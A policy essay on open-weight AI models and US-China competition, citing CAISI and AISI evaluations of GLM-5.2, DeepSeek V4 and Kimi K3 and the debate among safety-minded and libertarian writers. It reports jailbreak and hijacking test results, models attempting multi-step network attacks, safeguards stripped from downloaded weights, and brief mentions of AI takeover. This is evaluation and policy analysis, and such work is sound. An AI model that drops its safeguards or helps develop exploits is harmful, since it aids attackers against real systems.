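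CAISI's later work showed that this isn't true of Chinese models in general. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), published in July, tested an open model from the Beijing company formerly called Zhipu AI. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 malicious cyber requests, even with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. None of 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded against it, although it was hijacked sooner than closed American models when CAISI developed attacks specifically for it. It did badly on other tests, answering sensitive biological questions much more often than the American models and never refusing when CAISI used it as an agent to develop software exploits.

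These tests compare complete American products with a Chinese model alone. CAISI tested the safeguards of GPT-5.5 and several Claude Opus models through cloud services, with the same external filters that ordinary customers get. It downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on government servers without such filters, and it warned that Z.ai's own service might behave differently. This is a fair test of what people get when they download GLM-5.2.

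CAISI also called its results a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse GLM-5.2, because someone who downloads the model can remove its safeguards. The same applies to gpt-oss and every other open model the Action Plan is meant to encourage. Strong refusals protect against casual misuse and against jailbreaks by a chatbot operator's customers, but they do little to stop an attacker who has the weights and some skill.

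### From refusals to capabilities

A model's capabilities matter more once an attacker has removed its safeguards, and CAISI's evaluations help estimate the marginal risk in that case. They show how long open models take to match earlier closed ones, an interval NTIA had called the policymaking runway.

CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, tested in April, performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months older. By DeepSeek's own figures, the gap was about two months. CAISI's estimate is more reliable because it committed to its benchmarks in advance and kept some of them private. GLM-5.2, released in June, was similar overall to a closed American model from six months earlier, and its cyber skills were similar to those of one from four months earlier. A government that waited for a dangerous capability to appear in a closed model would therefore have had less than a year to prepare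 for an open version.

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI tested it jointly. In one test in their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), K3 attacked a simulated company network. The full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so this shows only that K3 could attack small, poorly defended systems. K3 also never achieved the most serious kind of exploit, which lets an attacker run any code on the target, in any of 41 tasks, while the best models did so in 20 on average.

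K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. It added a moderate amount of risk over GLM-5.2, the strongest open model a month earlier, and was weaker than the closed American models. But anyone with enough hardware could run K3 without filters. These findings are much closer to the evidence NTIA wanted in 2024 than the 94% figure is, and they would be equally worrying about an American release.

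Two of the findings against DeepSeek, on cost and censorship, have also weakened. V4 Pro cost less than the most competitive American model, GPT-5.4 mini, on five of seven benchmarks, with differences ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. Censorship depends heavily on the language of the prompt. When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with about 26% of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish or Arabic. Censorship is therefore a much smaller problem for a developer in Mexico or Egypt than for Chinese speakers abroad.

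### What the government and American companies did next

In June 2026, Ball estimated in Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI* that agencies had carried out 30% to 40% of the plan. His estimate includes classified military projects, and he gave no separate figure for open models.

The most ambitious federal open-model project came from the Energy Department, which the plan's passage on open models doesn't mention. The department runs 17 national laboratories and leads the Genesis Mission, a programme President Trump created in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) reported in May that Reflection AI, an American startup aiming to build leading open-weight models, would supply models to the laboratories. In July the department and another startup, Arcee, announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific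 research.

The Department of Energy (2026) followed this on 7 August with the Genesis Open Models Initiative, which asks universities, companies and laboratories to contribute models, scientific data and expertise. The first deadline, for data to use in the early stages of training, was a week later. The department expects to open further rounds every three months. Reviewers check, among other things, whether a contribution is scientifically useful and whether its owner has the right to share it.

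The Department of Energy's *About Genesis-Science-1* explains why the laboratories want open weights. They may need to run a model on their own computers, adapt it to a specialised field and keep the same version for years, without permanently depending on someone else's API. This applies the Action Plan's arguments about sensitive data and research to the government itself. The department planned to train Genesis-Science-1 on realistic work, such as modernising old Fortran code or sorting out conflicting logs from a simulation, and to release the weights with a technical report. It also warned that open weights still require permissions, secure test environments and audit logs.

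Genesis-Science-1 goes further than the plan by making the government a partner in building an open model, but it doesn't fully settle who pays. *Genesis-Science-1* (2026) reports that Arcee secured the computing power itself and will do the training. Arcee has worked cheaply so far, and a Fortune headline on its website puts the cost of four earlier models at $20 million. Its largest Trinity model has 400 billion parameters, but Genesis-Science-1 is built for laboratory work and is unlikely to replace Qwen in a startup's product.

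Other American companies have released open models. OpenAI published gpt-oss within two weeks of the plan, too soon for the plan to have caused it, and Google continued its Gemma series. Ball, who was about to join OpenAI, told Cognitive Revolution that gpt-oss had done reasonably well while it was state of the art and that the latest Gemma model was well regarded. But CAISI probably found the world's most capable open-weight model in Beijing in June 2026, eleven months after the White House called for American leadership.

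## What Chinese releases did to safety-motivated positions

People who urged caution about open weights in 2024 had mostly assumed that a few Western companies made the release decisions that mattered. After DeepSeek-R1, they had to answer the argument that restricting an American model prevents very little if anyone can download an equally capable Chinese one.

Ben Brooks made a version of this argument on a Lawfare podcast, warning that an American withdrawal from open models would leave a vacuum for China and other countries to fill. Tech Policy Press' *Is Open Source AI Really the Dangerous Path*, a reply to Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, puts it more sharply. A company can cut off customers who misuse its API, but someone who plans an attack with a downloaded model was never a customer, and most of the developers who publish the best weights are "outside Washington's reach".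 Thousands of versions of open models with the safeguards removed are already on Hugging Face, according to Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*

### If China already has one

The strength of this argument depends on timing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people attempt 1,000 attacks of some kind each year and 4% succeed. Either a new American open-weight model or an equivalent Chinese one would raise that to 5%, but whichever came second would not raise it further.

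| | Successful attacks, first six months | Successful attacks, next six months | Attacks prevented by withholding the American model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese equivalent is already out | 25 either way | 25 either way | 0 |
| Chinese equivalent arrives six months later | 25 if the American developer publishes, 20 if not | 25 either way | 5 |

Withholding the American model achieves nothing in the first case and prevents five successful attacks in the second. Few people would restrict a widely useful model to stop five phishing campaigns, but more would do so to stop five engineered epidemics.

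So the argument holds only where the American model has no lead. People who extend it to models that do have a lead, on the grounds that China will catch up anyway, assume that a Chinese developer will certainly publish an equivalent. If there were only an even chance of that, withholding the American model would prevent 7.5 attacks a year on average. Chinese releases of dangerous capabilities became less certain in late 2026. Ding and Anderson report that after Beijing proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November, and Moonshot did much the same with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

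The case for an American release also assumes that it wouldn't help China catch up, but Chinese developers can download the model, study its design and build on it. If it is ahead of their own models, releasing it gives them the same capabilities and may help them build their next model sooner.

OpenAI used a careful version of the availability argument when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) wrote that they gave marginal risk more weight than in earlier releases. They compared gpt-oss with DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, all Chinese open models. On most biology tests, at least one existing open model scored close to a version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had deliberately trained to be dangerous. The exception was a test of troubleshooting laboratory work, on which gpt-oss was clearly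 better. OpenAI concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that the release would not significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

OpenAI relied partly on the comparison with Chinese models, but it also checked that the dangerous version stayed below its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. Without an absolute limit like this, the next Chinese company could justify its own release by citing gpt-oss.

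### How far behind the open models are

The best estimate of the lead comes from Britain's AI Security Institute. In July 2026, its paper *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

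AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as reverse engineering, cryptography and finding vulnerabilities. Some suited a data analyst with little security knowledge, and eight needed the skills of someone with at least ten years' experience. A model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. AISI then found a closed model with a similar success rate and counted the months between the two release dates. It also tested the models on attacks against simulated company networks, including the 32-step attack it later used to test Kimi K3.

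| Open model | Closest closed model on short tasks | Gap | Result on the 32-step attack | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | about 4 months | level with Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 months | below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 months |

The headline range fits GLM-5.2 but understates how far DeepSeek's model lagged. DeepSeek's model got less far into the network than a closed model that was seven months older and not among the best at cyberattacks. AISI gives the network results less weight because they come from fewer tests. But a real break-in is more like the 32-step attack than a short puzzle, so the longer gap may matter more.

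The estimate does not cover biology. It probably understates the open models' abilities slightly, since AISI made no special effort to draw out their best performance. When AISI made the estimate, no open model matched Anthropic's Mythos Preview or OpenAI's GPT-5.5, two closed models that showed a sharp jump in cyber skills in April 2026, and AISI did not predict when one would.

Other estimates are similar. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz thought K3 was at least four months behind the best closed models in general ability, and most likely six. A Mozilla report in September put the gap at just over four months, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*. But progress has also sped up ("the months are denser now," Mowshowitz writes), so a five-month gap in 2026 may represent as much capability as a longer one did in 2025.

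Price also matters to an attacker. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek's weaker model for the price of one with Claude.

### Preparing before a capability spreads

In 2025 Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, proposed treating the gap as an "adaptation buffer", a limited period in which society knows what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Her *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* accepted most of the safety camp's case, including that AI could make hugely destructive attacks much easier and that a single one could be catastrophic. But she thought that trying to keep dangerous models out of circulation indefinitely would fail and would require invasive controls.

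Toner's reason was that the cost of matching a given capability falls quickly once someone has achieved it. Training the most advanced model takes a huge computing cluster, which governments can track. But helping a novice hack a power grid takes a fixed level of skill, and reaching that level may take a huge cluster today and only a gaming computer in a couple of years. She compared this to a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking, until inspectors had to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land. Her argument would apply even if China published nothing, though Chinese releases shorten the time available.

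Toner suggested using that time to help critical infrastructure operators improve their security, to screen orders for synthetic DNA, to stockpile protective equipment, and to develop vaccines that work against many viruses. She also supported delaying open releases of new capabilities, the same "precautionary friction" that the Carnegie group had asked for in 2024.

Anthropic tried something similar in April 2026 with Project Glasswing. It kept Mythos Preview out of general release and gave selected organisations access for defensive work, warning that such capabilities would soon spread. mtslive argued in *Moonshot's Red Queen* that the head start had lasted only three months and ten days, until Moonshot announced Kimi K3. This claim was premature, since AISI and CAISI later found K3 well behind the best American models at cyberattacks.

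The buffer may still be too short to help much, as Toner acknowledged. In the invented example, a six-month delay prevents five attacks. If defenders use the time to bring the success rate back down to 4%, the Chinese model then gives attackers no advantage; otherwise, they gain the same advantage six months later. A software company can fix a known flaw in a few months, but a water utility may need years to replace old control systems. Biological threats are harder still to prepare for, and Amodei points out that protecting people against a new virus takes years even in the best case, as it did with Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID vaccine programme. A few months would help there only if most of the preparation were already done.

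Toner also limited her argument to misuse by people. She was much less confident that society could adapt in this way to AI systems that escape human control.

### Safer American open models

Some people with safety concerns now want the United States to release more open models. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that open models are harder to make safe but calls a ban "a big mistake", because it would leave the rest of the world with Chinese ones. Hedlin wants American researchers to develop guardrails that users can't easily strip out and ways of removing dangerous abilities from models. This research needs computing capacity, and by one estimate the United States has 75% of the world's supply. American developers could then spread the methods through their own releases, and Washington could share them with Beijing, as it once shared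 nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union.

To pay for this, Hedlin proposes an advance market commitment. The government would promise a fixed sum to any American developer whose open model met set performance and safety standards, and would pay only on delivery. Unlike the Action Plan, this would give companies a way to recover the cost of training a leading open model. Hedlin thinks the commitment would cost tens of billions of dollars. Agencies that need customised models would also favour American open ones when buying, and closed developers could sell American open-weight companies the right to distil their models.

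A safer American release protects the people who use it, but someone who wants to make a weapon can still download a less safe Chinese model. Hedlin's plan would therefore reduce misuse only if Chinese developers adopted the same methods or stopped publishing their model weights.

The methods also need a lot more work. AISI says no current approach guarantees safety. OpenAI cut several biological datasets in gpt-oss's training by about half, yet Wallace and colleagues found the model about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes regular American releases after independent risk tests, but admits that few models will be both strong enough to beat Chinese ones and safe enough to publish.

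### Chips, distillation and tests for every capable model

On 27 July 2026, as officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models, Anthropic published a statement by Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good".

Amodei's main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or to repress its own people. This fear applies whether or not that government publishes the weights. The most dangerous model could be one that a company trains in secret for the Chinese army. He also fears that people will use AI for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that models will have serious alignment problems. He thinks open weights from any country could make these risks worse.

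A ban on business use would help with neither, he argued, because the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Ding and Anderson report that in October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said hackers had used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. An American ban on business use would not have kept the model from those hackers. It might serve a different goal, protecting American companies from having their own AI agents hijacked.

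Amodei called for three measures instead:

- stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and crack down on smuggling;
- deter distillation on an industrial scale, which he thinks lets China build better models than its chips would otherwise allow;
- require safety tests before release for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, American or foreign.

Chip controls and efforts to deter distillation both have weaknesses. Just Security argues that China's progress with open weights has exposed the limits of relying on control of key technologies such as chips. Toner's distinction helps explain which limits matter. Chip controls can reduce the number of organisations able to train the largest models, but they can't stop people from running a published one. They might lengthen the delay before a capability spreads, but they wouldn't prevent it from spreading. Deterring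 distillation would also, at best, slow China's progress, since Amodei doesn't claim that all of that progress depends on distillation.

Testers can measure what an open model can do without its safeguards, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This addresses a common criticism, described in Tech Policy Press' *US Governments AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because anyone can remove them. Making foreign developers take part is harder. Moonshot did not submit K3 for the White House's voluntary 30-day review, according to Zvi. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global, and so would need Beijing's agreement.

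Amodei doesn't say what should happen to an open model that fails the test. If the developer can still release it, the test achieves little, but if the developer has to keep it closed, the policy bans some open-weight models. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* similarly calls his position ambiguous, because he praises open models without dangerous capabilities while the industry expects open models to have dangerous hacking skills within a year.

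### Does openness favour defenders?

Amodei agreed with much of the technology industry's July letter in defence of open weights, but not with its view of security. The letter, quoted at length in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026), argues that open models let a broad community "identify vulnerabilities, develop safeguards, and improve them over time". Frank likewise expects an open ecosystem to find and fix weaknesses faster. Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders, above all in biology, where sufficiently capable models may let people quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials.

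The answer probably differs between cybersecurity and biology. A researcher who finds a software flaw with an open model can help fix it for millions of users, although attackers will still find people who haven't installed the fix. Nobody can protect millions of people from a new virus that quickly. Amodei wants rigorous tests to settle the question, but a test before release can measure only what a model can do, not how fast hospitals install security updates or factories produce vaccines.

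People on both sides have money at stake. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) calls Anthropic the most prominent company that has not signed the letter. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and two of Amodei's three measures would hold back its cheaper Chinese rivals, although he says he has never aimed to protect American companies from competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety concerns were "very genuinely held", but that companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI were vulnerable to cheaper alternatives. Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that many people shaping the discussion have an incentive to play down how capable open models are.

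The letter's signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers to run them on, and Hugging Face distributes them. OpenAI, which also signed, supports tighter limits on China's access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware. These interests are a reason to give extra weight to AISI's measurements, since the institute sells neither models nor chips.

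### An agreement with Beijing

The other response is to negotiate with China. In May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued for official talks on AI safety because a model built in San Francisco or Shenzhen can cause catastrophic harm anywhere. In June, The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) called open-weight models an "unusually promising" subject for coordination if both governments negotiate in good faith. Amodei also thinks limited cooperation against AI-made biological weapons may be possible, since China would be as exposed to them as anyone else.

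Trump and Xi made some progress on AI at their summit that May. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent announced plans for a "protocol" to keep AI models away from nonstate actors. China's foreign ministry confirmed the two leaders had agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI. But CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found little sign that they had discussed much beyond shared safety standards, and Washington had issued no matching statement.

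Bessent's aim is also hard to reconcile with open weights, which criminals and terrorists can download too. An effective protocol would therefore have to limit what companies in both countries may publish, but the Action Plan leaves that decision to the developer. Hedlin thinks strong American open models would make such a deal easier, because both countries would be giving something up. Otherwise, China could see the proposal as an excuse to hold back its AI industry.

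Beijing might accept some limits. Webster thinks it has not yet decided how to balance openness with control. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)*, reads Beijing's proposed export controls as a sign that it can stop the flow of open models whenever it wants.

Some Chinese developers are already taking precautions without an agreement. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, said in November that models' cyber skills, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm". Before publishing GLM-5.3 in August, Z.AI reviewed the model's security and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems. But one analyst told Ding and Anderson that Beijing increasingly sees cyber capabilities as strategic assets. It may therefore want to keep them for itself. That would slow their spread to criminals but would not address Amodei's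 first fear.

### Who changed their minds

Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, came closest to revising a factual belief. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) wrote that most ideas about AI safety policy assume a small number of companies that can control how people use their models. He thought publishing the weights of a model like Kimi K3 would "completely change this" by spreading powerful AI that nobody can control. He expected this to bring many benefits as well as unknown dangers.

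In August 2026 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, described most AI safety organisations as "quietly neutral" on open weights and said he was neutral too. He doubted that powerful open models could last, but thought that campaigning against them would use up the movement's political capital and fail. He argued that governments rarely prepare for a disaster but react strongly after the first small one. He would rather save the effort for the risk of AI takeover, because a superintelligent system might give no warning.

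This strategy depends on small disasters coming before large ones. Alexander admits that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that a major attack might come without a minor one before it. And if a ban came only after the first attack, the model used in that attack would still be in circulation.

Alexander changed his mind about one fact, which concerned computing power rather than China. When OpenAI planned to publish its work in 2016, he objected because he assumed that anyone with a model could improve it and compete with the leading developers. He now thinks most people who download a model can use it but lack the computing power to improve it.

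AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had recommended similar restraint in *When is it important that open-weight models aren’t released?* (2025). He estimated that open models that could significantly help amateurs with biological weapons would cause about 100,000 deaths a year on average, mostly through a small chance of a pandemic like COVID. The estimate is very rough. He put COVID's toll at about 30 million deaths and the added chance of such a pandemic at "somewhat more than 0.1%" a year, but a 0.1% chance works out to only 30,000 deaths a year, and the chance would have to be about 0.33% to reach 100,000.

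Even so, Greenblatt advised people who worry mainly about AI takeover not to campaign against such releases. He thought open models help outside researchers study AI safety and make the public more aware of what AI can do, and that the resulting drop in takeover risk probably outweighs the deaths. None of his reasons involved China. But his estimate compares a world with such open models to a world without any, so if a Chinese company had already published one, an equivalent American model would add far fewer deaths.

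Amodei's position barely changed. Seven months before K3, Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant factor under American control in whether China caught up. Mowshowitz did not change his position either. He complained that people declare America's lead over whenever a strong Chinese model comes out, then use this to argue against safety precautions. He noted that an unofficial early score put K3 exactly where the trend of earlier Chinese models predicted, about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic.

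## What Chinese releases did to libertarian positions

People who opposed restrictions on open weights for libertarian reasons did not have to change their position after DeepSeek-R1. They gained a second argument, that the United States needs open models to compete with China, and it persuaded officials who had never cared much about the freedom to publish software. But this argument supports openness only while openness serves the nation. Some of the people who used it soon asked for public money and for models built on American values, which libertarians do not usually want the government to promote.

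### Speech, permission and power

The older arguments have nothing to do with China. One treats publishing weights as speech. CDT (2024), a civil-liberties group rather than a libertarian one, told NTIA that the First Amendment might limit what the government could do about open models. In *Banning What Beats Us*, polispandit (2026) recalls that the government backed down from controlling source code in the 1990s after a federal court ruled that it was protected speech. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, points out that instructions for building weapons have long appeared in books, magazines and online videos. But unlike a book, a capable model can answer follow-up questions, correct a reader's mistakes and, in a cyberattack, do some of the work itself.

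Another argument, which its supporters call "permissionless innovation", is that nobody should need permission to build or release a new technology, and that the law should punish only people who cause harm. The Abundance Institute (2024), which favours light regulation of new technology, said in its comment to NTIA that a model's risks would depend mainly on how people used it and much less on whether it was open. That is true of most harms, but openness affects whether anyone can stop a harmful use once it has started. The threat of punishment also deters fraud better than it deters someone willing to start an epidemic.

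The last argument is that open models limit concentrated power. In *Open-Weight*, an item in the libertarian magazine Reason, Wolfe (2026) quotes John Villasenor of Brookings, who warns that a market run by a few closed providers would mean an "overconcentration of power". Those providers could also shape regulation to keep competitors out. Libertarians worry at least as much about state power. During Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War, Lambert asked in Interconnects' *Dean Ball on open models and government control* why anyone in the world would let a single American company or government control their access to AI.

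That question became more pressing in June 2026, when a Commerce Department order took Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 offline worldwide for 18 days. The department was worried about cyberattacks, but the R Street Institute's *Model Panic* concludes that Washington had found a kill switch for the technology. American companies lost access along with foreign ones, even though export controls are meant to deal with foreigners. Anyone running downloaded weights could have kept working, which would be a good reason to want open models even if China had never published one.

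R Street also claims, with less support, that the order gave Chinese developers a boost, noting that Zhipu released GLM-5.2 the next day. But Zhipu must have finished training the model before the order, and R Street gives no figures for customers who switched.

R Street also argues that Anthropic's attempt to limit access to the earlier Mythos Preview had failed within weeks. Two security firms, Vidoc and Aisle, got comparable results by running several older open models together on the same code. Their task was easier because they already knew which programs contained serious flaws. AISI found in July that no open model matched Mythos Preview at cyberattacks, but it tested models one at a time, so its result doesn't directly refute the firms' findings.

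### What the competition argument added

Opponents of restriction had already won most of the legal fights before R1. NTIA had advised against limits for the time being, and California's governor had vetoed SB 1047. At the end of Biden's term, the Commerce Department also left open weights out of a new export rule because their benefits "currently outweigh the risks" (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026, *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*).

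Libertarian positions had not won active support from the government, and competition with China helped them get it. After R1, Brooks argued against a bill to cut off trade in AI models with China, describing open technology as "a vessel to transmit U.S. influence abroad". David Sacks, who had helped write the Action Plan, made a similar argument using Kimi K3. In Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026), he says that America will win the race if it keeps its current approach, and that the danger is "bureaucratic controls", driven partly by companies seeking rules that protect them.

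A libertarian could agree with both men about what to do, but would disagree with their reasoning in other cases:

| Question | Argument from principle | Argument from competition with China |
|---|---|---|
| May an American company publish a model that Chinese companies will copy? | Yes | Only if America gains more from it than China does |
| May an American company build on Qwen? | Yes | It would be better if it didn't |
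| Should taxpayers fund open models? | Usually not | Yes, if companies won't produce enough of them |
| Whose values should a model reflect? | Whichever its developers and users choose | American ones |

Many writers use both arguments without separating them. Villasenor's Brookings article, *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership*, says the greatest potential threat to that leadership would be policies that hold back domestic open-weight development. This argument protects Americans who want to publish a model, but not those who want to use a Chinese one such as Kimi.

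The R Street Institute's position has a similar tension. Its earlier paper, *Open-Source AI in America*, describes China's open releases as a deliberate effort to embed Chinese standards and values in the world's digital infrastructure, and warns that the releases could threaten national security. *Model Panic* says that open source is no more Chinese than closed source is democratic, and that treating either as a national allegiance leads to bad policy. These claims are compatible, since a government can use a neutral method for its own purposes. But the earlier paper encourages the suspicion of foreign models that *Model Panic* warns against.

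*Model Panic* also argues that if Beijing restricts its best models, the case for American open models will become even more pressing, because they could be the only ones that neither government controls. R Street would therefore favour American openness whether or not China kept publishing, which suggests that China was never its main reason.

Wolfe uses the competition argument most mildly, tentatively suggesting that America could beat China at its own game instead of trying to starve it of resources. Wolfe thus accepts that there is a race but asks nothing of the government. Wolfe also cites a Reuters report about World Liberty Financial, a crypto firm backed by the Trump family. WorldClaw, a Hong Kong venture, uses the firm's tokens, and Chinese companies developed 43 of the 90 models it offers. That gives libertarians a further reason to doubt that officials would apply limits on Chinese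 AI evenly.

### Public money and American values

Ramaswamy and Perault wrote their April 2026 paper for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups, so it is better described as commercial than libertarian. Libertarians would still like much of it. The paper tells lawmakers to "ban the bans", to pursue people who misuse a model rather than its developer, and to watch for laws that would amount to a ban without being written as one. For example, a law that required developers to revoke licences would make open-source releases impossible, because their licences can't be revoked. The paper also objects that early drafts of New York's RAISE Act covered any model deployed in the state, so a programmer in Texas could have fallen under New York law because someone else downloaded their model and deployed it there.

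Ramaswamy and Perault then ask the government for a great deal of help. They want agencies to buy open tools, fund their development and build computing centres for startups and researchers. They cite a longstanding federal policy of treating open and proprietary software equally, but also point out that a government preference for open tools would lead more developers to choose them. One precedent they cite is Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, which spent over €24.6 million on more than 60 projects. That averages about €400,000 per project, enough to maintain useful software but less than a tenth of the cost of DeepSeek's final training run for V3. An American programme meant to produce rivals to Kimi would have to be far larger.

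Much of the justification is competition with China. The paper presents the choice as one between AI built on "American values" and AI built by others, and says that 80% of developers who use open-source tools use Chinese ones. That figure appears to be a guess that Martin Casado, a partner at the same firm, made about startups pitching to it, which the paper extends to every developer who builds on open models. A libertarian could accept the paper's case against bans and reject its case for spending, because the first doesn't depend on the second.

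In October 2026, the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, proposed a condition for the antitrust "safe harbor" that leading American AI companies were asking Congress to grant. The safe harbor would let them cooperate against threats such as distillation without breaking competition law. Companies that used it would have to release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk tests. The institute thinks developers choose Chinese models partly because American releases are too sporadic to plan around.

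The institute admits that this is a market intervention but calls it "minimally impairing". Participation would be voluntary, which answers the objection that the freedom to publish includes the freedom not to. A libertarian might object more strongly to letting the largest companies cooperate in ways the law forbids to others. Taxpayers wouldn't have to pay for training, which makes the proposal closer to libertarian principles than Andreessen Horowitz's. But the government would still be using a legal privilege to obtain products that the market hasn't supplied.

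### Dean Ball's objection

In July 2026 Dean Ball argued that open weights discourage private investment and may lead to state control, which ought to worry libertarians. In 2024 he had called for America to win the open-source race, and he had then drafted the Action Plan. By July 2026 he was head of strategic futures at OpenAI. He posted six observations on X on 17 July, the day after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, and onusoz (2026) reproduces them in full.

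Ball wrote that open-weight models are "inherently decelerationist" because they "deter further AI capex" (capital spending, mostly on chips and data centres). He was surprised that self-described accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, were so enthusiastic about these models, and he suspected they liked them mainly for being impossible to govern.

Ball explained his reasoning more clearly in a June essay, while Anthropic's two models were still offline. In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he writes that companies recover the cost of a leading model in the few months after its release, before competition reduces their margins. Every week of delay uses up part of that period. He added that nobody was building $100 billion data centres to serve whichever 100 companies the government would allow. He was criticising government restrictions on closed models, and in July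 he applied much the same reasoning to free competitors.

Ball also thought that a world dominated by open weights would probably end in "full AI communism", in which the state provides AI as public infrastructure. He called this a dystopia and said China was proposing exactly that. As evidence that open weights lead there, he recalled that accelerationists had lobbied him while he was in government for a federally funded data centre costing at least $10 billion, so that startups could train models at a subsidy and give them away. He claimed every open-weights advocate he had met eventually conceded that AI would end up this way.

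Ball then caused even more anger by guessing that the Trump administration would create enough regulatory risk to make regulated companies avoid Chinese models, without banning them. Sacks called this "weaponization of regulatory uncertainty" and "completely unacceptable", according to News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026). Ball replied that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation.

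In a longer clarification, which Zvi quotes, Ball stood by his earlier advocacy and his work in government. He had written in 2024 that America would almost certainly need to lead in open-source AI, because open software tends to set global standards, and that frontier AI might one day become too dangerous to publish. He now thought that day was approaching but not yet here, and he expected governments to tolerate less risk than he would. The competition argument can therefore work against openness, since Ball had valued open models partly for what they did for America and could withdraw his support if they began to threaten its security.

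Ball works at OpenAI, which sells closed models, and that is a reason to examine his argument carefully. But Zvi says the post was consistent with what Ball had said before he joined, and it didn't match the company's public position. In Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson says Chinese advances "are not an argument against openness".

### Stout's reply

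Stout (2026) answered Ball within a week from a free-market position in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an article on the law and economics blog Truth on the Market. Stout agrees that if open models can catch up within a few quarters, parts of the model business are becoming commodities, products that buyers choose mainly on price. But Stout doesn't consider that communism, since wheat is also a commodity and private farmers grow it for profit. Models also still differ in how cheaply and how well they do a particular task, so an American company can stay competitive even after a rival has copied its model.

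Ball's prediction also assumes that if AI becomes a public good, the state will have to provide it. Economists call something a public good when one person's use leaves just as much for others and nobody can easily be kept from using it. Published weights fit this definition well, but Stout notes that open-source software does too, and private parties supply it. Companies support Linux, for instance, because it increases demand for their other products, such as cloud computing.

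Linux is an imperfect comparison, because many companies can each pay for a small improvement to it, whereas someone has to pay for a large training run before there is a model to share. Zvi doubts that sponsorship like Google's support for Android could sustain AI investment at its present level. A sponsor can also lose interest. In Big Technology's *Everything You Need to Know About Kimi K3*, the Meta researcher Ravid Shwartz Ziv says that a few researchers at big companies usually make the decision to release open models, and that it "can change next week". Private companies may well keep supplying good open models but be unwilling to pay for the best ones.

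The requests for public money from Andreessen Horowitz and others therefore give Ball's prediction some support. But subsidised training is very different from state-provided AI, because private companies would still decide what to build, run the models and sell products based on them. The demand for subsidies also comes largely from people who want American models that can beat China's, so those who don't mind using Kimi have less reason to ask for public money.

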